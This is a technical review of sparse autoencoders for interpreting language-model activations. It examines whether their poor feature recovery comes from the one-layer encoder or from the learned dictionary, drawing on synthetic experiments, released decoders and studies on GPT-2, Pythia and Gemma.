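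In the three-direction example with λ = 0.1, the tied encoder E = Dᵀ with no bias returns (0.8, 0, 0) for the true code (1, 0.4, 0). This gives Q = 0.20, against a minimum of 0.13. One ISTA pass changes the code to (0.77, 0.17, 0), which restores the missing feature and closes about three quarters of the gap.

This convenience depends on the L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no λ, and its natural objective is to minimize reconstruction error with at most k active features. Finding that minimum is generally intractable for large dictionaries. A greedy search gives only an upper bound on the minimum, so it may understate the gap.

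### A limit that more training cannot remove

In a variational autoencoder, a larger inference network may close the gap, but the encoder of a sparse autoencoder has a fixed form. The impossibility theorem shows that an encoder of this form cannot recover every code exactly. A similar argument shows that it cannot always minimize Q, which is a slightly different task because the penalty makes the best code differ from the true one.

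Consider a ReLU encoder and two features, i and j, that can be active together. Their strengths, a and c, vary independently over a range well above λ. Let ρ be the inner product of their directions, and assume the dictionary's coherence is at most 1/3, which ensures that no third feature enters the best code.

1. When feature i is active alone, its best strength is a − λ/2. The encoder's output for it is Cᵢᵢa + bᵢ, so Cᵢᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = −λ/2.
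2. When both features are active, the best strength for feature i is a − (λ/2)/(1 + ρ), which does not depend on c. Therefore Cᵢⱼ = 0, and the encoder's output is again a − λ/2.
3. The two values agree only if ρ = 0.

Any overlap between such features therefore leaves a positive gap, whatever the encoder's weights. The same equations apply to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which pass the pre-activations of selected features through unchanged. They also apply to two overlapping directions in a plane, where there is no superposition. In that case an encoder can recover the true code exactly, and its gap is proportional to λ², so the gap becomes negligible as the penalty shrinks.

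The obstacle is the encoder's single layer, not the use of the same function for every input. When Q has a unique minimizer, that minimizer is a continuous, piecewise linear function of y, which a ReLU network with enough layers and units can represent exactly.

The sparse prior is what makes the extra layers necessary. If the penalty were λ‖s‖², which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, the minimizer would be

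(DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀy

The same matrix computes this for every activation, so a linear encoder would have no amortization gap, no matter how much larger N was than M. But for small λ the result is close to the smallest-norm solution of y = Ds, which is rarely sparse.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive inference network generalizes poorly, and that restricting it can keep both the encoder and the generative model from overfitting. Cremer and colleagues saw such overfitting on Fashion-MNIST. Their model with a larger encoder and their model with a flexible variational family gave held-out images similar log-probabilities, but the model with the larger encoder had a clearly lower ELBO on those images. The amortization gap on training data can therefore understate the gap on new inputs, and this also applies to a multi-layer encoder for sparse codes.

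### When the better objective gives the worse code

Because the L1 penalty lowers strengths, even an encoder with no gap slightly understates them. A strong penalty can also remove an active feature altogether. In the three-direction example with λ = 0.5, the code that minimizes Q for the activation of (1, 0.4, 0) is (0.55, 0, 0):

| Code | Q | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0, 0), the minimizer | 0.458 | 0 |
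| (0.8, 0, 0), from E = Dᵀ with no bias | 0.520 | 0.063 |
| (1, 0.4, 0), the true code | 0.700 | 0.243 |

The true code has the largest excess of the three. An encoder with E = Dᵀ and a bias of −0.25 returns (0.55, 0, 0), so it has no gap on this activation, even though it misses the second feature and gives the first at little more than half its strength.

When the dictionary is wrong, better inference can make the code worse. Suppose training has learned three directions that are each rotated ten degrees towards the next, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. With a penalty close to zero, per-input inference reconstructs the activation almost perfectly with the code (1.09, 0, 0.20), which wrongly includes feature 3. The tied ReLU encoder for the same dictionary returns (0.98, 0, 0). Its squared reconstruction error is higher, at 0.03, but its code has the right support and nearly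 the right strength.

A variational autoencoder can also have a tight bound without its latent codes matching any real property of the data. Many of its users only need a good model of the data, though, and the ELBO is a reasonable measure of that. Users of sparse autoencoders want to know which features are active, so *Stop Probing, Start Coding* defines the amortization gap by how accurately each method recovers the true code. This gap can be measured only on data with known codes. The paper also distinguishes amortized inference, where an encoder learns to find codes for a given dictionary, from amortized autoencoding, where the model learns the dictionary as well. Sparse autoencoders do the latter, so when one is compared with a method that has its own dictionary, the difference in recovery reflects both encoder errors and dictionary errors.

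## Measurements with known codes

Researchers can separate encoder errors from dictionary errors on synthetic data, because they choose D and s themselves and compute y = Ds. Such experiments have produced two explanations for why sparse autoencoders give poor codes. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the problem to the one-layer encoder, while *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes it mostly to the learned dictionary.

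Both papers score codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true feature with one learned feature, correlates their strengths across inputs, and averages the absolute correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. Comparing directions instead of strengths gives a separate score for the dictionary. MCC doesn't depend on the scale of each feature, so an encoder that halves every strength still scores 1. But the gain conflict in the three-direction example, where a feature comes out at full strength when alone and at half strength in a pair, lowers the score.

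### One experiment in three versions

O'Neill and colleagues used N = 16 features, M = 8 dimensions and exactly K = 3 active features per input. For a generic dictionary of this size, each activation has only one code with three active features, because M exceeds 2K. They compared the one-layer ReLU encoder with multilayer encoders, which add a hidden layer, and with two methods that search for each code separately.

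In the first version, both kinds of encoder trained directly on the true codes, so neither had to learn a dictionary. The training loss was one minus the cosine similarity between the output and the true code. A multilayer encoder with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. Wider encoders needed more computation per training step, but multilayer encoders of every width passed the one-layer encoder's final score after about the same total computation.

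The second version fixed the decoder at the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct activations. The multilayer encoders scored nearly 10% higher, and those with 32 hidden units did as well as those with 256. Per-input inference, starting from the one-layer encoder's output, scored highest. However, it also had an L1 penalty, which the encoders' stated objective lacks, so its lead may not come from the per-input search alone.

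In the third version, each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training activations. Sparse coding, which uses per-input inference throughout training, scored over 10% higher on codes than the other methods. The multilayer encoder's codes were only slightly better than the one-layer encoder's, but its dictionary was about 10% better and about as good as sparse coding's.

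| Given | Comparison with the one-layer encoder | Difference in code MCC | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True codes | Multilayer encoder | About 0.1 | Encoder only |
| True dictionary | Multilayer encoder | Nearly 10% | Encoder only |
| True dictionary | Per-input inference | Largest | Inference and objective |
| Neither | Multilayer encoder | Slight | Encoder and resulting dictionary |
| Neither | Per-input inference on the one-layer autoencoder's dictionary | Almost none | Inference |
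| Neither | Sparse coding | Over 10% | Inference and dictionary |

The first two rows best isolate the encoder's effect. They probably give a lower bound on how much its single layer worsens recovery, because a multilayer encoder might not find the best codes either. In the fifth row, the dictionary came from training and a better search on it hardly helped, which points towards the other explanation.

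The differences between methods are easier to interpret than the absolute scores. O'Neill and colleagues describe the active strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative. ReLU cannot output negative numbers, and an encoder that returned every positive strength exactly and zero otherwise would have an MCC of about 0.73. Some reported scores are higher, so the experiments may have used non-negative strengths.

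Their implementation of sparse coding was also basic. When they replaced it with LARS, a standard solver for the lasso, both the codes and the dictionary improved markedly, so per-input inference can probably do better than the third version's results. In a sweep over N and M with three or nine active features, even the basic implementation beat the one-layer encoder almost everywhere, with the largest gains where recovery should be possible according to compressed sensing theory. Multilayer encoders trained without known codes or a known dictionary performed similarly to the one-layer encoder throughout.

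### More features and unequal features

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the known-codes experiment with N = 1,000, M = 200 and K = 20, using 500,000 training samples. Multilayer encoders with 256 to 1,024 hidden units again beat the one-layer encoder, and all of them overtook it at about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. O'Neill and colleagues describe the gap as "even more pronounced" than at the small size in the main text, but as only slightly larger in the appendix.

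They suggest that the gap is larger because more dimensions give features more opportunities to interfere. Yet total interference on a feature is weaker in the larger run, where at the interference floor it is typically 0.28 times an active feature's strength, compared with 0.45 in the small run. The larger gap may instead come from the number of inactive features that the encoder has to keep at zero, which rises from 13 to 980. The encoder's disadvantage persists in the larger run, but this run did not test dictionary learning at that size.

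Another variant made some features more common and stronger than others, following a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls in proportion to rank. The effect depended on what the methods had to learn:

| Given | MCC, equal features | MCC, Zipf features |
|---|---|---|
| True codes (multilayer encoder) | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| True dictionary (best score) | About 0.75 | About 0.85 |
| Neither (range across methods) | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

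When some features occurred more often than others, inferring the codes was easier, but learning both the codes and the feature directions from activations was harder, probably because rare features provide few examples to learn from. Sparse coding still scored highest when both had to be learned, though by a smaller margin.

### Testing on withheld combinations

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* asks whether encoders still work when familiar features occur in new combinations. Its dictionaries are random Gaussian matrices, and active strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. The training data include two kinds of input:

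- Feature 1 is active, and the other K − 1 active features come from the first half of the list.
- Feature 1 is inactive, and the K active features can come from anywhere else in the list.

Every feature occurs in training, but feature 1 never occurs with features from the second half. The test on withheld combinations pairs feature 1 with those features. An encoder can learn to use features from the first half as evidence for feature 1, and the test removes that evidence.

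FISTA with the true dictionary provides a ceiling. It needs no training, so in principle withheld combinations are no harder for it than familiar ones. The experiments section reports an MCC of at least 0.95 at every N for familiar combinations, while the conclusion reports at least 0.83 for withheld ones. In the withheld test, features 2 to N/2 are never active, so their correlations are undefined and the score depends on how the calculation treats them. Both figures are far above the autoencoders' scores, but 0.83 is not the "near-perfect" recovery described in the introduction and conclusion.

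The first sweep varied the number of dimensions, M, for N between 50 and 200 and K between 3 and 10. FISTA with the true dictionary improved sharply once M reached about 2K ln(N/K). Autoencoders also improved with M but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5, even where M was more than large enough. An appendix to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* concludes that the encoder is the bottleneck, which conflicts with the paper's main conclusion. The plateau is weak evidence for this, because the interference floor falls to zero as M approaches N, so a one-layer encoder with the right dictionary could recover the codes almost perfectly. A low score at large M therefore suggests that training failed to find a good solution.

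The second sweep varied the amount of training data at N = 100, K = 10 and M = 47. It included DL-FISTA, which alternates between finding codes by FISTA and updating the dictionary. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The MCC of ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU's fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. At this problem size, a lack of training data does not explain the autoencoders' failure.

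Too little training data may explain failures at larger sizes, though. In the third sweep, N rose from 50 to 10,000 with K = 10, and DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3. The training set had 5,000 samples, so at N = 10,000 each feature was active in about five of them on average, which gives any method little information about the feature's direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* did not repeat the data sweep at that size.

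The number of dimensions in the third sweep is also uncertain. According to the text, M/N stayed fixed, but the results suggest that M grew as 2K ln(N/K). For independent features, the best linear readout has a correlation of about √(M/N) with the true strengths. If M/N had stayed at 0.47, its value at N = 100, the correlation would be about 0.7. The reported correlation for a linear readout at N = 10,000 is less than 0.1, which is much closer to the 0.12 expected with about 140 dimensions.

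### Replacing the encoder but keeping its dictionary

To separate encoder errors from dictionary errors, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary and compares three ways of finding codes: the original encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. FISTA would close the gap if the encoder were the only problem, but if the dictionary points in the wrong directions, FISTA can only find better codes for that dictionary.

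All three methods had an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary. Starting from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 passes, as expected for a convex objective. Rescaling the learned directions also made no difference. The directions themselves were wrong, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions of only about 0.2 to 0.35 at N = 5,000.

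The main comparison set FISTA's penalty to 0.1, whereas the autoencoders had trained with a penalty of 0.0001. When the experimenters tuned FISTA's penalty at N = 5,000, the MCC for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries rose from about 0.25 with the original encoder to as much as 0.4 with FISTA, still far below the ceiling of about 0.95.

TopK at N = 100 is a larger exception. Its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on withheld combinations. In the data sweep, the TopK encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss in this case came from the encoder. The paper is inconsistent about larger N. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears, but a figure caption gives a cosine similarity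 above 0.9 at every N.

Another measurement compares the features each encoder activates with those that are truly active. At N = 5,000, ReLU activated about 120 features and JumpReLU about 300, when only ten were truly active. TopK activated the right number, but only 3% of those features were correct. Because the measurement identifies each learned feature by its direction, even a perfect encoder would score badly with a wrong dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* nevertheless treats it as a measurement of the encoder alone.

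At N = 5,000, the encoder's form accounts for a loss of perhaps 0.2 in MCC, but not for scores of 0.15 to 0.4. This estimate uses M = 125, which is 2K ln(N/K) for K = 10, and assumes a JumpReLU encoder that uses the true dictionary, with E = Dᵀ and a threshold of 0.6. Under these assumptions, the Gaussian approximation for random supports gives an MCC of about 0.8.

A multilayer encoder would not necessarily solve the problem of new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* added a hidden layer of 256 units to an encoder for three features in two dimensions. Recovery became nearly perfect on the two pairs of features used in training but failed completely on the withheld pair, because the encoder assigned those activations to combinations from training. These activations lie in a part of the plane that the training data did not cover, so the data did not determine the encoder's output there.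 Per-input inference with the true dictionary does not have this problem.

### When the dictionary is good, the encoder is the main problem

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the two explanations fit together. The experiment repeated the same test at several dictionary sizes, with M = 768 dimensions, about 60 active features per input and one million training samples. Even at the largest size, each feature was active in nearly 5,000 samples on average. The table gives the results when all features are equally common.

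| Autoencoder | N | Cosine similarity of dictionary | MCC, own encoder | MCC, FISTA on same dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

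For the ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 features, replacing the encoder removed about 85% of the shortfall from a perfect score, but with 12,288 features it removed only about 1%. The encoder's share of the shortfall therefore depends on how well the autoencoder learned the dictionary, which differed greatly between these settings.

O'Neill and colleagues showed the encoder's shortfall most clearly when it did not have to learn a dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* mostly tested dictionaries that were already poor. Its conclusion holds for those dictionaries, but its published abstract describes the failure more generally, as "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem". Choi and colleagues' results at 3,072 features contradict that general claim.

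### Can a limited encoder cause a poor dictionary?

Replacing the encoder after training cannot show why the dictionary is poor. Mencattini and colleagues describe training as a two-level problem in which the outer level optimizes the dictionary using only codes the encoder can produce. A limited encoder could therefore make the dictionary worse during training, much as a variational autoencoder's decoder adapts to the codes it receives.

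One step of training shows how. For given codes ŝ, gradient descent on the reconstruction error moves dᵢ in the direction

(y − Dŝ)ŝᵢ, averaged over inputs

Suppose the dictionary is already correct. Per-input inference with a negligible penalty returns the true code, so y − Dŝ is zero and the dictionary stays where it is. In the three-direction example, however, the encoder E = Dᵀ returns (0.8, 0, 0) for the code (1, 0.4, 0). The unexplained part of the activation is

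y − 0.8d₁ = 0.2d₁ + 0.4d₂

and the update pulls d₁ towards d₂. If feature 1 occurs just as often with feature 3 at strength 0.4, the two pulls cancel exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. If it occurs more often with feature 2, d₁ drifts away from its true direction.

Encoder errors are therefore most harmful when features occur together unevenly. Synthetic data with random supports largely lack this unevenness, so they may understate the effect in real networks. They can still reveal another problem, that training may never get close to the right dictionary.

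Several results suggest that better inference during training improves the dictionary. In the third version of the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the one-layer and multilayer autoencoders had the same kind of decoder, but the multilayer one learned a dictionary that was about 10% better. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, DL-FISTA started from the TopK autoencoder's dictionary at N = 100 and raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of updates. Starting from a random dictionary, it took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Training with the encoder had thus produced a useful dictionary that training with per-input inference could still improve.

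The most striking evidence comes from ConSDL, a method by Choi and colleagues that uses FISTA to find each input's code before every dictionary update. It recovered both dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of four dictionary sizes and four degrees of inequality in feature frequency, including those with 12,288 features, where the ReLU and TopK autoencoders failed. This success shows that the data contained enough information to learn the dictionary. But ConSDL also refits the strengths to remove shrinkage and penalizes similar directions that are active together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from per-input inference.

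A one-layer encoder can learn a good dictionary, as the cosine similarities of 0.98 at N = 3,072 show. The training penalty can also cause a poor dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of all features at smaller values of N. With codes that dense, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the true directions. The autoencoders' penalty was a thousand times weaker than FISTA's, and the paper varied the penalty only for FISTA.

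A stronger penalty does not always fix the problem. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01. The codes had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at a time when features occurred independently. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet no autoencoder recovered the whole dictionary, and at most 3.6% of features in any setting had a learned direction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. Doubling the training time for one setting barely changed the results.

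The learned codes had between 75 and 123 active features on average, more than the 64 dimensions of the activations. This explains how reconstruction could be so accurate with such a poor dictionary. If the strengths can have either sign, 64 linearly independent directions can represent any activation in 64 dimensions, and a larger set can do so even with non-negative strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces the same problem to the training loss, which compares activations with their reconstructions but not the learned codes with the true ones. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the objective or the optimization is the cause.

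A cleaner experiment would start several training runs from the same dictionary, with the same data, penalty and rule for updating D, and change only the source of the codes:

- a one-layer encoder that trains together with the dictionary, as usual
- a one-layer encoder that trains to convergence before every dictionary update
- a multilayer encoder that also trains to convergence before every update
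- per-input inference

The same FISTA procedure would then evaluate every learned dictionary. If the second run produced a better dictionary than the first, the encoder's failure to keep up with a changing dictionary would be part of the problem. If the third and fourth runs produced still better dictionaries, the limit would be in what one layer can express. Repeating the experiment with features that occur together unevenly would test whether the pull on d₁ in the example matters in practice.

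### A dictionary trained to suit its encoder

Joint training can also help the encoder. The supervised TopK encoders in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* learned from known codes while the dictionary adapted to them. They restored nearly perfect alignment between two networks once M exceeded K ln(N/K). With N = 1,024 and K = 32 or 64, that threshold is only 111 or 177 dimensions.

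The codes in this experiment are unusually easy to recover. The experimenters drew 1,024 numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept only the largest 32 or 64. Almost all the active strengths are therefore above 0.9, so the codes are nearly binary. Once the encoder has identified the active features, it can give them all nearly the same strength with little error.

The alignment score is also less strict than MCC. Its linear regression can combine several recovered features to approximate a true one, so a high score does not require a one-to-one match between learned and true features.

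The same paper then reports results for ordinary TopK autoencoders trained on the activations alone, without the true codes. Their alignment scores came close to those of the supervised encoders when M was above K ln(N/K). This is much better than the plateau at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The two results do not contradict each other, because the strengths and the scoring both differ. Measuring MCC on the codes from these autoencoders, and repeating the training with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, would show how much of the success depends on the scoring and the strengths.

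## Evidence from language models

Nobody can compute an MCC for a real language model because the true codes are unknown, as are the true dictionary, the number of features N and the number K that are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* acknowledges that this rules out measuring recovery directly. Researchers have instead measured things that bear only indirectly on the encoder's limits, such as the geometry of learned dictionaries, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and the accuracy of classifiers that take the estimated codes as input.

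### The geometry of released dictionaries

The least interference a linear readout can achieve depends only on the dictionary, so anyone can compute it from a published decoder matrix without running the language model. Borobia and colleagues did this for 40 released matrices. They scaled every column to unit length, computed each direction's leverage, and used the leverages to find the mean squared interference under the best linear readout. They divided this by the interference floor for the same N and M. A ratio of 1 means all directions have equal leverage.

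The paper's abstract describes the sample as 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP down-projections, but its introduction calls all 40 matrices published sparse autoencoders. The abstract's count is consistent with the paper's account of where the matrices came from, which traces the down-projections to LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution with attention. A down-projection is the matrix an MLP uses to add its neurons' outputs to the activation, so its columns are directions that the language model learned itself. The evidence about sparse autoencoders therefore rests on the 24 decoders, which come from Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 models.

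Borobia and colleagues used the seven random dictionaries described earlier as controls. These dictionaries have the same shapes as the released matrices, and their ratios are at most 1.0005. All 40 released matrices had higher ratios than their controls, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

The highest ratio belongs to layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, whose dictionary has 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the same shape as in the earlier worked example. Since the ratio is for squared interference, typical interference there is about 10% above the floor. Error rates near a threshold are sensitive to even this small increase. With 64 random active features of strength 1 and a threshold of 0.6, the Gaussian approximation predicts that the share of inputs with exactly the right support would fall from about 95% at the floor to about 76%. This calculation assumes that the extra interference is spread evenly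 over all features. In the released dictionaries, a few features with very low leverage account for much of it, so most features would be less affected than predicted and a few much more.

The ratio varied more with the choice of layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer. For one layer of Pythia-160M, it was 1.067 with about five directions per dimension and 1.073 with about 85.

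Training a sparse autoencoder might produce uneven leverage regardless of the activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released dictionaries that can be used to test this. One set was trained on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, and the other on the same layers of a copy with random weights, using the same data and training recipe. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy and at least 1.0105 for the trained model. The uneven leverage therefore seems to reflect something the language model learned, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

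Uneven leverage can be harmless. A dictionary that places many of its directions where activations vary most gives those directions low leverage, and similar directions do no harm if their features never occur together.

### Earlier guaranteed failure

Low leverage also lowers the number of active features at which a threshold is certain to fail. In the convex-hull test, κᵢ is the smallest K at which no single threshold detects feature i in every permitted code. It depends on how little total weight the other directions need to reproduce dᵢ. Among all weights v with Σ vⱼdⱼ = dᵢ, the smallest possible sum of squares is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage of feature i. If hᵢ is at most 1/2, none of these weights exceeds 1 in absolute value, as the test requires. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for binary features,

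κᵢ ≤ 1 + √((N − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ))

When every feature has the mean leverage M/N, this limit on K is the same as the one from the interference floor. For a feature with lower leverage, failure is guaranteed at a smaller K.

Borobia and colleagues applied a leverage condition to the lowest-leverage feature in each matrix. All 40 released matrices reached guaranteed failure at values of K between 13 and 45, with 4 to 40 fewer active features than their random controls.

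The abstract adds that a random dictionary is "still safe" at a sparsity where the released one already fails. That does not follow, because the condition guarantees failure above a certain K but not success below it. Random dictionaries can fail at a much lower K. For N = 800 and M = 400, the bound above is about 29 at the mean leverage, but one feature had κ = 8.91 in the exact test. Borobia and colleagues did not run the exact test on the released matrices, so these results do not show which dictionaries fail first in practice.

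The failure results are also worst-case and come from a preprint. They concern one feature in its least favourable combinations, which may never occur in text. Borobia and colleagues did not compare these results with reconstruction quality or with the effects of changing a feature in the model. They also note that a learned feature that never activates still affects the leverage of every other feature, so two autoencoders with identical outputs can receive different scores.

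### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training different encoders on the same activations, taken from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small over 406 million tokens of web text. They tested the usual one-layer ReLU encoder against a multilayer encoder with 8,448 hidden units and against the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which infers each input's code iteratively. Each method learned its own dictionary of 16,896 directions.

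| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Mean number of active features | Features that never activate | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Multilayer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative (LCA) | 0.070 | 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The multilayer encoder had about 10% less reconstruction error than the one-layer encoder and used 13% fewer active features. The iterative method used about half as many active features as the one-layer encoder but had a higher error. None of its feature strengths were exactly zero, and O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below 0.00001, so its count depends on that cut-off. The table does not show whether the iterative method or the one-layer encoder has the better trade-off between error and number of active features, because that would require results for several penalty weights.

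To score interpretability, O'Neill and colleagues drew 500 features at random from each method. GPT-4o explained each feature using the ten tokens that activated it most and the output tokens that the feature made more or less likely. A second instance of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The interpretability score is the F1 score of these predictions, which is high only if the second instance finds most of the activating examples and raises few false alarms.

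Medians of about 0.6 are low for this test. Each feature had at least five activating and five non-activating examples. If the two kinds are equally common, predicting that every example activates the feature scores 0.67. The multilayer encoder's 0.83 is clearly better, but the other two methods' scores provide little evidence that their typical features have clear meanings.

O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856 for the difference between the methods, but with one score for each of 1,500 features, that statistic cannot exceed 1,499. Either the test used more observations than the description implies, or the number is wrong. The difference in medians is still large.

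It is unclear whether better inference caused the higher scores. If it did, the iterative method should also have benefited, since it searches for each code separately. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that poor training lowered its scores, because they had not optimized their implementation for an experiment of this size. They regard the multilayer encoder's advantage as unexplained. They also note that they did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and that judging features only by their strongest activations can miss what weaker ones mean. Because each method learned its own dictionary, the results do not separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's.

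### Classifying text with Pythia and Gemma

If sparse codes recover meaningful features, a simple classifier should be able to use them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the sentiment of a product review. For each dataset, it compared logistic classifiers trained on three inputs: the raw activations, the codes from a sparse autoencoder, and the codes from DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary using per-input inference. The dictionaries had 2,048 directions for layer 4 of Pythia-70M and 16,384 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives mean accuracy on held-out text, in per cent.

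| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Pythia, DL-FISTA led both alternatives by 0.17 percentage points, or about one text in 600. The paper reports a similar variation, 0.16 points, for the raw-activation classifier over three training runs. The caption of the Pythia results names Gemma by mistake, but the text makes clear that the results are for Pythia.

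The differences on Gemma were larger. DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 points, and its classifiers made about 22% fewer errors on average. It beat raw activations on six of the eight, with a mean lead of only 0.17 points. The paper says autoencoder codes never did better than raw activations, but on one dataset of news articles the codes scored 94.62 and raw activations 94.55, a difference well within the margin of error.

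Accuracy on these tasks is weak evidence that the codes are correct, because a logistic classifier can combine many learned features, none of which has to match a true feature. Raw activations also do well, so a single linear readout is enough for most of these labels. This is compatible with the theory, in which a linear readout can work well on typical inputs even if it fails on some combinations. The datasets do not test unfamiliar combinations, on which encoders performed poorly in the synthetic experiments.

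The comparison also does not show whether DL-FISTA's lead comes from its inference or its dictionary. Running FISTA on the TopK autoencoder's dictionary would help separate the two, but the paper reports this test only for synthetic data. The paper's account of the general cause also differs between versions. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that the amortization gap dominates all other sources of error, while another version names dictionary learning as the limiting factor. The results on Pythia and Gemma are consistent with either explanation.

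### Absorption and splitting

Some faults of sparse autoencoders can be detected without knowing the true dictionary, because people know how certain concepts are related. Every text about algebra, for example, is also about mathematics. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied two faults that arise with hierarchies like this one. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature such as mathematics with narrower ones such as algebra and geometry. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs where it should, because a narrower feature represents the general concept on those inputs instead.

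Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute both faults to the shared encoder, along with features that never activate or activate too often. They found that making codes sparser typically worsened several of these problems at once. When they reduced the encoder's role, either by refining its codes for each input or by replacing it with per-input inference, they report that the problems became significantly less severe. They also propose an alternative that requires less computation, in which different groups of features have their own encoders. Features are grouped by how widely the activations that trigger them vary in direction.

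Another explanation, given in *A is for Absorption*, is that optimizing for sparsity causes absorption. *C²R* (2026) proves for two learned features that an L1 penalty or a TopK limit favours a dictionary with absorption or splitting over one that keeps the features separate, if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

Suppose that mathematics and algebra have perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂, and that algebra never occurs without mathematics. A text about algebra then produces the activation d₁ + d₂. Two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

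| Dictionary | Code for an algebra text | Active features | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary gives the sparser code, but its mathematics feature is off for a text about algebra. Both dictionaries represent other mathematical texts equally well, since those texts need only d₁. The objective itself favors the second dictionary, so training with per-input inference favors it too.

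On the second dictionary, a more accurate search can cause absorption that a simple encoder avoids. For any small L1 penalty, per-input inference sets the mathematics feature to zero, even though the text is about mathematics. A tied encoder with no bias correctly activates the feature, with a strength of 1, because the inner product of d₁ + d₂ with d₁ is 1. However, it reconstructs the activation badly, as 2d₁ + d₂.

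The encoder might still contribute by dropping a general feature that the dictionary represents separately. In that case, per-input inference could restore the feature. But if training has already merged the directions, recovering the feature requires changing the dictionary, not just the inference method.

### What the next layer can read

The encoder's limits may matter less if the network being studied shares them. A neuron in the next layer applies one linear map and one nonlinear function to its input, much as a single-layer encoder does for each feature. If no such neuron can isolate a feature, the next layer may be unable to use it, and a stronger encoder might recover information that the network does not use. O'Neill and colleagues trace the preference for simple encoders to this concern but consider it too restrictive, because the activations result from many rounds of attention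 and feed-forward computation. Later layers can also compute more together than one layer can alone, and could correct interference step by step, much as ISTA does. Borobia and colleagues describe a theoretical design by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which layers that combine features alternate with layers that correct errors. They also cite experimental evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) of error correction for specific features in large language models. A feature that the next layer cannot isolate may therefore still affect the output several layers later. Changing the feature's strength in the activation and observing the output would show whether the network uses it, but neither the GPT-2 comparison nor the classification tests did this.
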